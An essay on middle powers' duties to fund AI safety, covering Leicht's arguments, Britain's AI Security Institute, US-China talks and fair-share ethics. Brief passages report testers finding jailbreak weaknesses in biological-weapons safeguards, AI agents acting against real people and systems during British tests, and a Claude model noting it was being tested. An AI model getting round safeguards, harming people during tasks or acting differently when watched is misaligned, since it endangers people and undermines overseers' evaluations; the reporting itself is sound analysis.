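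Some problems need solving only once. In 2017 a malicious program disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, until one researcher found a way to switch it off. Mathematical methods for proving that an AI system meets its specification might be similar, because everyone could use them once somebody had found them. If Large has the best laboratory for such a problem, Small achieves nothing by running a worse one and should send its money or researchers to Large.

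That advice depends on knowing in advance which laboratory will succeed, and in research people usually don't. Suppose ten laboratories try ten different ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Putting all the money into one laboratory would be better only if it raised that laboratory's chance above 65%. So a small country can do well by backing a neglected idea, provided it can pay for a proper test. If it can't, it should find partners, as Canada did when Germany agreed to share the cost of LawZero.

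A contribution can also be worth making even if it will probably change nothing. Suppose that developers will adopt a new safeguard once enough studies show that it works, and that the number needed is equally likely to be any number from one to a hundred. Each study then has a 1% chance of being the one that persuades them. A country that pleads lack of influence has to show that its chance of making a difference is too small to matter given what is at stake.

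### Can other countries influence American developers?

The analyst Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that foreign attempts to change how American companies develop AI were always doubtful and are now failing.

The European Union's AI Act is Leicht's main example. Its enforcement has been delayed repeatedly, and he thinks it reflects what people believed about AI in 2023, because the technology moves much faster than the European Commission. If a rule became expensive for a developer, it could ask the American government to press Europe to drop the rule. Leicht concedes that the safety part of the accompanying code of practice is an effective tool for implementing the law. But he doubts that it secures enough openness beyond what California already requires to justify the effort.

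Leicht is even less impressed by the campaign for the United Nations to adopt "red lines", or limits that no AI developer may cross. He thinks most of the people with real power over AI have never heard of it, and that no American government would let other countries decide what American companies may build. European privacy law did change business practice abroad, but he thinks this kind of regulation works best the first time, while officials settle the details without much public attention. AI now gets a lot of attention. He adds that foreign pressure can backfire, because American safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European rules.

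Leicht looks at a proposal from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, to see what real leverage would take. As he describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He praises the proposal's honesty but thinks the countries would never stay united, since each would gain so much by leaving.

Experts disagree about whether Europe's code affects AI models sold elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Another view is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that has signed the code will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide than to build a separate model for Europe. If that is right, Europe may influence models used in the United States even if the US government objects.

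The events of September 2026 support Leicht's view of who holds the power, since one White House request was enough to cut off British testers. But the American position changed quickly. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration dropped the request in October and that, two days before this news came out, President Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements before. Nobody has shown that foreign governments caused either change. Still, if the United States starts to write its own rules, it may want evidence gathered by other countries.

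Leicht's argument is mainly about forcing developers to change, but a company that would fight a foreign law may still welcome a foreign tester who finds a flaw in its product. He also wants middle powers to prepare for the misuse of AI, largely in their own interest, for example by developing defensive technology before the matching attacks become common. He thinks lobbying for treaties takes away from this work because the AI safety movement has few skilled people and limited funds. If he is right, Finland should change what it contributes, but it still has no excuse for contributing nothing.

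### What Britain's testers have changed

The British institute's work is the best evidence against a country's claim that it has no influence. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute tried to get past the safeguards that stop OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to fix its products and retrain the software that detects dangerous requests. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found weaknesses in their systems (MLex, *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes*, 2025). Some of these weaknesses were new to the companies, according to CyberScoop.

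The companies' own confirmation is good evidence that the institute changed the products. They have some reason to flatter a government that might regulate them, but they would be unlikely to do so by admitting to security flaws. It is much harder to estimate how much harm the fixes prevented, because the companies might have found the flaws later on their own, and attackers may know of others.

There is less evidence for the institute's wider influence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes the Australian analyst Olivia Shen, who calls the institute a template for other countries. One of the institute's leaders visited Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. But Shen helped to organise the visit, and Australia had already backed the creation of such institutes at the Seoul summit in 2024. The visit may have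 helped, but Australia could well have opened its institute anyway.

The institute has influenced its own government. In late November 2026 it briefed Burnham on the growing risks, and he had the letter published. The letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham then promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wants its members to agree that humans must keep control of AI, developers must be open about the risks, and independent experts must be able to check their work, but the other members have not yet agreed to any of this.

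All this influence depends on the developers' goodwill. The AI Security Institute describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it said it wanted to contribute to better industry practice and was "not seeking to mandate requirements". So Britain can tell a company about a flaw but usually can't make the company fix it.

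### A shared report and a research agenda

The *International AI Safety Report* is also largely the work of countries outside the American-Chinese rivalry. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal, and the British institute and Mila in Quebec supply its secretariat. The governments that back the report don't necessarily agree with its contents, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They record that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier AI, but nothing suggests that the report prompted the companies to do so.

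The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) draws on the report's account of the risks and borrows the way it organises safety work. It came out of a meeting of scientists in Singapore in May 2026, which more than 100 people from 13 countries attended. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

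Singapore, a country of six million people, did well to bring American and Chinese competitors together. The Singapore document argues for cooperation on some safety research, which it calls an "area of mutual interest" because rivals lose little by sharing it and all suffer if there is an accident. Boeing and Airbus share safety information for the same reason. The participants also gave more weight than in 2025 to preparing society for AI failures and misuse, since efforts to prevent incidents had not been enough.

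But nobody has to follow the agenda, and there is no evidence yet that any developer has changed its research because of it. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. They conclude that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger reasons to use them. This weakens the case that a country can meet its duty by paying for research alone.

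One item on the Singapore list supports Canada's choice of project. The participants want research on using AI systems that don't act on their own as guardrails for agents, much as LawZero proposes. This support is not independent, however, because Bengio founded LawZero and sat on the committee that guided the document.

### When a contribution backfires

Safety work can cause harm, as it did when AI agents acted against real people and systems during the British institute's tests. The institute has since changed how it runs such tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Tests can also give false reassurance. The testing organisation Apollo Research noticed that one of Anthropic's Claude models often said it was being tested, and concluded that the test results were not reliable evidence of how the model would really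 behave. A government with too few skilled testers may do better to support an experienced institute than to issue certificates it can't justify.

A subtler danger is that safety research may make AI more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train an AI system by asking people which of two results they preferred. They hoped the method would help such systems do what people want. It did, but it also made language models much better products. One of these, ChatGPT, set off a commercial race.

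Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work by how easily it can be kept apart from research that makes AI more capable:

| Easier to separate | Harder to separate |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Alignment research that requires a deep understanding of advanced AI |
| Procedures for testing whether a system is safe | Tests that themselves rely on advanced AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Work that makes systems more reliable |
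| Tools for auditing and explaining what a system does | Methods for supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

The boundary is unclear in places. Blomquist and colleagues recommend treating tools for seeing inside a model as separable, even though engineers also find them useful. One practical test is whether a company that cared nothing about safety would pay for the result. It would pay for a more reliable model but not for a better incident report. Public money usually adds more when it funds work that such a company wouldn't pay for, because companies already have a reason to fund the rest.

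Governments can still have reason to fund research in the right-hand column. It includes some of the work most relevant to keeping control of advanced AI, and a government grant is unlikely to speed up the industry much. Suppose a country spends $100 million on research, and half of it makes AI more capable. That $50 million is 0.05% of an industry that invests $100 billion a year, while the other half would add 5% to a safety field that spends $1 billion. The grant looks worthwhile if every dollar is equally productive, but a cheap idea can matter far more than its cost suggests, as the 2017 method did.

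Governments can reduce the danger by deciding before the research starts who will see the results. Blomquist and colleagues suggest publishing the general principles but sharing sensitive details only through trusted intermediaries. This approach could suit LawZero's work, because a system that can predict what an AI agent will do might also help someone build a better agent. Canada and Germany could ask for an outside review before LawZero publishes any method with an obvious use in building better agents.

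## Must a country do its part when others do not?

Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI safety institute as the United States does on its own, even though American companies build many of the models that the British institute tests. A British taxpayer could fairly ask why this should continue. Philosophers usually work out a country's fair share by assuming every other country pays too. If some refuse, the rest might owe less than that share, exactly that share, or more.

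### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, are talking about AI safety but have so far promised each other little. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the governments would hold talks on the subject. The first talks took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Negotiators discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). At a summit in Washington days later, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree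 to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes a later interview in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In the same interview, he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week his government had further restricted China's access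 to advanced chips. The incident channel might stop a crisis from escalating, but none of these reported agreements commits either country to pay for joint safety research or to slow down.

Some developers say they want to slow down together. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would take one step alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which could require legal help from governments. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race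 that Amodei wanted to slow.

By November the White House had advocated steps similar to the outside evaluators, and Amodei was proposing legislation. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Ten countries and eight units

Suppose ten countries each owe one unit of effort towards preventing a disaster. Eight units are enough to prevent it, and the other two are a margin for error. Six countries give nothing. What the remaining four should do depends on which view of their duty is right:

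| View | Each willing country gives | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until others commit | 0 | 0 | Disaster |
| Give a fair share and no more | 1 | 4 | Disaster, with four units spent |
| Take up the slack | 2 | 8 | Disaster averted |

The case for waiting is stronger than the table suggests. A country that gives its unit without knowing what the others will do may waste it, and may also put itself at a disadvantage. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that someone who keeps agreements when nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others", and that no sensible rule could require this. Governments often make a similar complaint about climate change. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, notes that the US Senate cited unfairness as one reason for refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and that Trump cited it in 2017 as a reason for leaving the Paris Agreement.

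If all ten countries wait, however, the disaster happens even though every one was willing to contribute. A country that sincerely holds this view should therefore say what it is waiting for, because a country that neither contributes nor offers to is behaving exactly like the six that refuse. It could promise to give one unit as soon as seven others promise the same. If all ten made that promise, they would all have to contribute.

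Liam Murphy defends the fair-share view in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He regards helping others as a shared project and argues that nobody should have to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone took part. Otherwise, people who refuse to contribute would decide how much everyone else owes. In the example, the six countries would double what the other four owe by not taking part.

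Murphy limits how much a country must give up, but each of the four must still spend its unit where it will do the most good. If they can see they will never reach eight units, they should spend their four on something smaller, such as protecting hospitals from the disaster's effects. His view is also about helping, so a country whose own companies create the danger cannot use it as an excuse.

The problem with Murphy's limit is easiest to see in a rescue. Two children are drowning and two adults are on the bank, so each adult's fair share is one child. You pull out a child, the other adult walks away, and you could save the second child just as easily. On Murphy's view, you have already done your duty. He accepts that there would be something appalling about a person who stopped there, but he thinks we are reacting to that person's character, which doesn't prove that stopping is wrong. This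 is hard to believe, because we seem to be appalled that the child was left to die when she could so easily have been saved.

Anja Karnein's *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) explains that fairness is a matter between the people who ought to be sharing the work. The adult who walked away has treated you unfairly, and you may tell him so or make him pay for your ruined clothes. But the child has done nothing to you, so you can't refuse to help her because of what he did. Zofia Stemplowska's *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016) also defends a duty to take up the slack.

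The duty to take up the slack needs its own limit. If nine countries defaulted, the tenth would have to give eight units, which might ruin it, and a duty to help at moderate sacrifice doesn't extend that far. The willing countries also have to act together, because if one gives two units and the other three give one each, the total is only five. Each of the four therefore owes some effort to persuade the others, and a second unit if they will match it.

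### When the harm is a catastrophe

With most kinds of aid, stopping at a fair share still does some good. If four of ten donors pay their share of famine relief, roughly four-tenths of the hungry will eat. Preventing a catastrophe can be different, because half the necessary effort may achieve nothing.

McLaughlin (2024) argues in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that philosophers have tended to miss this because of how they set up the problem. They choose a limit on acceptable climate change, then divide the cost of staying within it. Any limit worth defending would rule out the collapse of civilisation, so they don't consider extinction. But they assume that everyone will pay their share. Many countries haven't, and the world is exceeding even the least demanding of these limits, so the outcomes they had excluded are possible again.

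Fair-share calculations in AI safety have the same weakness. If Canada's share of a $10 billion programme is 3%, paying it protects people as intended only if somebody pays the other 97%.

If a country stops at its fair share, it also can't rely on the defaulters to compensate the victims later, since human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. And unlike most donors, the willing countries would be among the victims. If each country would lose 20 units in the disaster, each of the four would lose 20 units by refusing to contribute one more. They would also impose the same loss on people in poor countries who never owed anything.

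McLaughlin suggests that the risk of catastrophe may justify protest that goes beyond peaceful civil disobedience, such as damaging property that causes high emissions, though he doesn't discuss taking up the slack. He also worries that invoking extinction can look like "a blank cheque". The same worry applies to governments. If the stakes are high enough to justify anything, they might seem to justify even the proposal Anton Leicht describes, in which middle powers threaten to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure.

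Making up for countries that don't contribute to safety research is nowhere near that extreme. If the United States and China paid nothing and the other rich countries funded the whole $10 billion programme, it would cost them about 0.03% of their combined national income each year. That is far more than they pay now, but it would not be a crushing burden for any government.

Nobody knows whether AI safety has a threshold. If each unit instead removed an eighth of the risk, the four fair shares would halve it, and four more units would remove the rest. Stopping at a fair share would then look less pointless, but there would still be a case for giving the extra units, because they would do as much good as the first ones.

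### Starting before the shares are settled

A government might accept that it has a duty to contribute to AI safety and still refuse to act until an international agreement sets its share. American governments have treated climate change in roughly this way, but the lack of an agreement does not excuse a country that is causing the harm. The United States and China must make their AI developers take basic precautions now, however governments later agree to divide the responsibility.

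Countries that aren't causing the harm have a better reason to ask what their share is, but they can often start without an exact answer. In the climate case, the United States has high emissions, grew rich partly by burning fossil fuels, and can afford to pay, so every common principle for dividing the burden gives it a large share. It should therefore begin even while the principles are disputed, because the disagreement affects only when it may stop. If it turns out to have paid too much, others can give it credit later.

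This argument carries over to the main hosts of AI, which cause much of the danger, profit from it and have the most money. It works less well for Canada, because its share depends on which principle is used. In the earlier four-country calculation, Canada owed $500 million a year if only ability to pay counted, and nothing if only contribution to the danger counted.

Even so, disagreement over Canada's exact share doesn't justify what it pays now. If the LawZero grant lasts five years, it and Canada's safety institute together cost about US$29 million a year. That would be Canada's full share only if ability to pay had a weight of about 6% in the formula. Anyone who gives it more weight should think Canada ought to pay more.

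### Do free-riders win?

The six countries in the example save six units and enjoy the same protection as the four that contributed. If they expect this, they have less reason to contribute next time. The willing countries may also drop out. When four countries provide everything needed, each gives two units. If one leaves, the other three must give 2.67 each, and if another leaves, the last two must give four each. A duty that falls on whichever countries are still willing could therefore exhaust them.

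Conditional offers are meant to prevent this. In 2009 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never raised its target to 30%. The offer did no harm, since Europe kept to the 20% target regardless, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded any other country.

Matching funds can give a reluctant country a stronger reason to join. In the earlier example of free-riding, every $100 million spent was worth $30 million to each of ten countries, so a country that paid alone lost $70 million. Suppose the other nine promise to add $30 million each if the tenth pays its $100 million. Total spending then rises by $370 million, which is worth $111 million to every country. After subtracting their own payments, the tenth country gains $11 million and the other nine gain $81 million each.

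But the tenth country may doubt that the other nine would withhold the money, since they can still go ahead without the tenth and gain $51 million each. It will doubt this more if they have announced that they feel morally bound to make up for countries that don't contribute. A country can't credibly threaten to let people die in order to punish its neighbour, and it would be wrong to carry out the threat.

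Conditions are safer when attached to benefits that people in danger don't depend on. The willing countries could publish safety findings that protect everyone, but let only contributors sit on the committee that chooses the research, exchange staff, or use new testing software early. These rewards are modest, but withholding them hurts the non-contributing government more than the public.

How much free-riding matters also depends on why a country isn't paying. After Trump stopped American payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries deal with climate change, Germany, Britain and France doubled their pledges in 2019. The United States paid again under President Biden and withdrew again under Trump. Its payments seem to have depended much more on who was president than on what Europe gave. The same is probably true of AI safety. There is little sign that the United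 States spends so little because it is counting on Britain, so closing the British institute would be unlikely to change American policy.

A country might do better to press or help the others to do their part. Simon Caney has written about these "second-order responsibilities" in climate ethics, which include making it easier for others to comply and putting pressure on them. For AI, a group of middle powers could publish what each government spends on safety, so that voters and journalists can compare. They could refuse to buy models for public use unless outside evaluators have examined them. They could also offer to train another country's testers, so that it can't use a lack of testers as an excuse.

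A country's second-order responsibility to persuade others to contribute doesn't replace its own contribution. A government that lectures the United States while paying nothing itself is unlikely to persuade anyone, and it may simply be choosing the duty that costs it least. But if a diplomat has a 1% chance of persuading the United States to spend another $1 billion on safety research, the attempt is worth $10 million in expected funding, roughly what several countries each give their AI safety institutes in a year.

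### Research alone, restraint together

Most of the argument so far has been about research, where one country can do another's part, just as Norway can offset a tonne of American emissions by cutting a tonne of its own. Restraint in AI development is different, because Norway has no frontier models to hold back.

What a host country can achieve alone depends on the kind of restraint:

| Action by one host country | Likely effect if its rival does nothing |
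|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Protects people everywhere if developers use it |
| Test its own models before release | Reduces the danger from those models |
| Delay a model by less than its lead | Buys time for safety work at little strategic cost |
| Stop development for years | Lets the rival take the lead, perhaps with less care |

Stopping alone could be useless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 10% if American and Chinese developers race each other and 4% if both slow down. If the Americans stop for several years and the Chinese take the lead at full speed, the chance could still be 10%, or higher if the Chinese developers were more careless. An American government that believed this would have a serious reason not to stop alone, and a Chinese government could reason the same way.

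That reason excuses little of what governments want it to excuse. A developer must still test its models, just as a farmer must mend his fence even if his neighbour's bull is already loose. Short delays are still possible too. The two open-weight models that Britain's institute tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. If Chinese developers are about that far behind more generally, American companies could spend an extra month or two on safety before each major release and still be ahead. The real gap could be smaller, since Chinese developers may have secret models, so this argument supports only a modest delay.

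Anthropic's plan makes a similar division. Letting evaluators in barely reduces a company's lead, so Amodei committed to it without waiting for anyone else. He thinks limiting the rate of progress requires other companies and governments to join. The distinction is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that is ahead, which is why Karpf would rather not leave the decision to the industry.

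A government that says it can't slow down alone should at least offer to slow down with others. Trump weakened that excuse in Shenzhen by opposing global rules. Xi's call for coordination is more promising, but it isn't yet a conditional offer because it has no terms that the United States could accept or refuse. The incident channel is a start because it gives the two countries some practice telling each other unwelcome facts.

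Neither the United States nor China is likely to keep an agreement to slow down AI development unless it can tell whether the other is cheating. Inspectors would need ways to check what a data centre is training without learning its owner's secrets. Finland or Canada could pay for research into such methods now, without waiting for either government, and could test them on computers within its own borders. This would be an unusually good use of a small country's money, because it could allow the United States and China to agree to restraint that would be too risky for either to adopt alone.

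## May a government put its own citizens first?

Compatriot priority is the view that a government may, or must, give extra weight to its own people's interests. Finland, for example, could pay for research that would let the United States and China check on each other's data centres. A Finnish minister who held this view could accept that AI endangers people everywhere and still want to spend the money on Finnish hospitals, because Finnish voters elected their government to look after Finland and some of them are waiting for operations.

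### Why fellow citizens might come first

The simplest argument for putting citizens first is that a government is its citizens' agent. A lawyer who gave away part of her client's claim because the other side was poorer would be betraying her client. A government is in a similar position, because its citizens provide its money and authority and can vote it out. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who held that a state spending its own money may consider "the welfare of its own citizens rather than that of aliens".

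Comparing a government to a lawyer doesn't fully settle whether it may put its own citizens first, because an agent may have to meet a client's obligations to others. An executor, for example, must pay a dead man's debts before she gives anything to his children. Similarly, if Finns have duties to people abroad, their government serves them by fulfilling those duties. The comparison leaves open whether Finns have such duties.

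David Miller offers a reason why citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that social justice applies within nations because their members share an identity, a past and institutions, as the Carnegie Council summarises his view. He denies that justice requires global equality. *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) lists his objections: global equality would put unacceptable burdens on the most productive countries, undermine their self-determination, and give every country less reason to take responsibility for its own future. Miller instead defends a minimum of basic rights for everyone, which each person's own state has the main duty to secure.

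Miller (2005) holds that how much weight a government may give its own citizens depends on what it is doing. It may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to gain a great deal for its citizens, but it may favour its citizens when giving help. Its duty to foreigners is weakest when it would be stepping in for someone else who has failed to act.

Valentini (2009), in *Social liberal or cosmopolitan?*, illustrates that last case with Mary, who is destitute because Anthony robbed her and refuses to give anything back. On Miller's view, Anthony owes her justice, while everyone else owes her only humanitarian help. The danger from frontier AI is similar. If American companies expose Kenyans to unjustified risks and the US government does nothing, Canada, as a bystander, is usually allowed to put its own schools and hospitals first. Some people's basic rights would then go unprotected because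 protecting them would require other countries to sacrifice too much social justice at home. Miller (2008), in *National responsibility and global justice*, calls this a "justice gap".

Valentini finds a tension between Miller's view that justice requires meeting everyone's basic needs and his view that what bystanders owe Mary depends on how she lost her money. If a flood had ruined her, those best placed to help would owe her help as a matter of justice. It is hard to see why her claim on them should be weaker because a robber did it. The result is just as odd for AI, since Kenyans would have a weaker claim to Canada's protection because the danger is somebody's fault.

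Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that full justice requires a state. He reasons that a state forces its members to obey its rules and also makes those rules in their name, so each member is entitled to ask why the rules leave her worse off than others. Foreigners are not entitled to ask this, in his view, because nobody asks them to accept the rules. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) quotes him as saying that a government need only show foreigners that its policies "do not violate their prepolitical human rights".

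A student and a professor in the Pomona class objected that, on Nagel's argument, people in a dictatorship might have a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, because people in a dictatorship have little responsibility for its rules. Other critics say that states coerce foreigners too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) gives examples such as guarded borders and World Trade Organization rules that poor countries can't realistically reject. American decisions about AI also shape Kenyans' lives without anyone asking whether they accept them. Nagel treats not being asked as a reason they can demand less, but it looks more like an additional complaint.

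John Rawls limited duties abroad in a different way. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of different peoples choosing rules for dealing with one another, without knowing how rich or powerful their own people were. He thought they would choose eight principles, including a duty to assist societies whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. The duty ends once a society can govern itself decently, even if it remains much poorer than its neighbours. Rawls also doubted that money would be the main form of assistance, since failing institutions may need advice and expertise more.

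Applied to AI, Rawls's duty could require rich countries to train Malawi's regulators until they can supervise the systems that Malawian clinics use. It would require nothing for Japan, which already governs itself well, although an AI disaster could kill as many people there. Read literally, the duty covers help for weak institutions and leaves out nearly all research on loss of control. But Rawls was writing about poverty and failed government. If representatives didn't know whether their people would build dangerous AI or only live with the risk, they would surely want some rule about preventing a disaster that could destroy every society at once.

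### Are fellow citizens so special?

Rawls argued that it is unfair for people to be much worse off because of the class or race they were born into, and his early critics extended this argument to nationality. Thomas Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency" and concluded that the rules of the world economy should also work to the advantage of the worst off. Charles Beitz argued that international trade already joins countries in a single scheme of cooperation. Brian Barry doubted that trade could do this, because prehistoric peoples exchanged pots and weapons without forming a common enterprise. Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, a reply to the philosopher Nils Holtug, objects that calling nationality "morally arbitrary" assumes what the critics need to prove.

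The case for a duty to contribute to AI safety mostly doesn't depend on this dispute, which is mainly about whether it is unjust for some countries to be far richer than others. Someone who thinks it is just for Norway to stay richer than Kenya forever can still think Norway should help prevent an engineered pandemic in both countries.

Goodin challenges the assumption that a state must always treat its own citizens better. A government may conscript its citizens and tax their earnings when they live abroad, but it may not do either to foreigners in other countries. American law once set a $560 million cap on what the operator of a civilian nuclear reactor could owe after an accident. Goodin points out that if a meltdown near Detroit had spread radiation into Canada, international law would not have accepted that cap on what Canadians could recover. By the same reasoning, Congress could cap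 the damages that an AI developer owes Americans, but not the damages it owes Kenyans.

Goodin objects to the idea that citizens have special claims because they support one another through work and taxes. He argues that societies don't choose their members on this basis. They refuse citizenship to foreigners who contribute a lot, and they rightly keep citizens who were born with severe disabilities and will always need more support than they can give.

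His own explanation is that special duties are general duties assigned to particular people. If a hundred bathers swam out to rescue one drowning man, they would get in each other's way, so beaches have lifeguards. Hospitals give each patient a particular doctor for a similar reason. On this account, citizenship gives each person a protector, and Finland looks after Finns because dividing the work this way is usually the best way to look after everyone.

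The arrangement stops justifying priority when someone's assigned protector can't protect them. If a hospital forgets to assign a patient to a doctor, all its doctors become responsible for him. Malawi's government is supposed to protect Malawians, but it can't inspect a data centre in Texas and has few people who could test a model. On Goodin's view, every state that can help therefore shares responsibility for protecting Malawians from frontier AI. He thinks protectors are so badly assigned across the world that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong.

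Many people will feel that this misdescribes their loyalties. A mother doesn't care for her son because society has found it efficient to give her the task. Goodin answers that arguments from personal attachment apply strongly to family and friends but only weakly, if at all, to millions of strangers with the same passport. He seems right that attachment to fellow citizens is weaker, but it may still matter. Finns, for example, have built hospitals together and rely on one another to pay for them. Even so, this attachment gives no reason to ignore a foreigner whose own government can't protect her.

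Eyal Benvenisti draws a more modest conclusion from the idea of sovereignty, which is that governments should act as trustees for humanity as well as for their citizens. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2017) compares traditional sovereignty to owning a large estate that rivers or deserts separate from everyone else's. Modern states affect one another far more than such landowners do. Benvenisti's summary of his argument in *AJIL Symposium* (2013) gives three reasons for trusteeship. People can't control their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape them. Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. And each state keeps others out of part of an earth that belongs to everyone.

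The duties Benvenisti derives are deliberately small, because the world has no good way to share larger burdens. Governments must consider foreigners' interests, let the people they affect have a say, and accommodate foreigners when they lose nothing by it. In a catastrophe they may even have to accept some loss. These duties apply whether or not other states do the same. Benvenisti hopes they will mainly restrain powerful countries, so Kenya could use his theory to demand a hearing when the US government decides how developers may release their models. For Finland, the duty that matters most is to accept losses in a catastrophe, though he doesn't say how large those losses may be.

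In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, including by rejecting a purely domestic view of states' responsibilities. The opinion gives some legal support to the general idea that states are trustees, but it doesn't show that they have accepted a trustee's duties over AI.

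### What both sides accept

These philosophers disagree about equality and about the nature of justice, but they agree on much that matters for AI safety:

| | Limits on harming foreigners | Help owed to foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Strict, whatever citizens would gain | A minimum of basic rights, with more weight for citizens |
| Nagel | No violations of their human rights | Humanitarian help against starvation and violence |
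| Rawls | Respect for human rights, and no war except in self-defence | Help until a society can govern itself decently |
| Goodin | In some ways stricter than for citizens | Protection that their own state fails to provide |
| Benvenisti | Their interests must count in decisions | Accommodation that costs nothing, and perhaps costly help in a catastrophe |

A few views are exceptions to this agreement. Libertarians reject forced aid to anyone, including fellow citizens. Alasdair MacIntyre held that "the moral standpoint and the patriotic standpoint" are incompatible, and a patriot who chose the second could dismiss the whole argument. Most people who defend putting compatriots first hold much more moderate views.

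Even those who think a government may put its own citizens first hold that it has a strict duty not to harm foreigners, so a host country cannot use that priority to excuse letting its AI developers endanger people abroad. A country such as Finland is mostly being asked to help, and the dispute there is about how much more weight a government may give to its citizens than to foreigners.

### Leicht's case for national interest

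Governments are more likely to hear from policy analysts than from philosophers. One such analyst, Leicht, argues that middle powers face serious dangers of their own from AI and that their governments are neglecting them. He thinks safety advocates could do more good by helping with these dangers than by trying to change what American companies build, but he doesn't argue that foreigners matter less.

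One danger is that criminals and terrorists may use AI against middle powers early, because their people are rich and their governments have been slow to prepare. Another is economic. If AI replaces workers in the United States, Washington can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lose their jobs, but if it replaces workers in Canada, much of the money may go to California, where Ottawa can't easily tax it. Leicht also fears that the uneven spread of AI could revive old conflicts, because a country that thinks its advantage is temporary may attack before losing it.

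Leicht thinks that safety advocates damage their standing when they ask a country to use its scarce influence to benefit the world. He complains that many have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race. A Canadian minister who suspects that her advisers are working for humanity rather than for Canada may stop listening to them.

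Other work on middle powers gives similar advice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can still lead in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies. Its summary lists three questions for them: how to guarantee their access to imported models, which part of the AI economy they can make themselves indispensable to, and how to support their citizens if income shifts from wages to profits abroad. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways to gain more control: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using systems from several countries to avoid depending on one.

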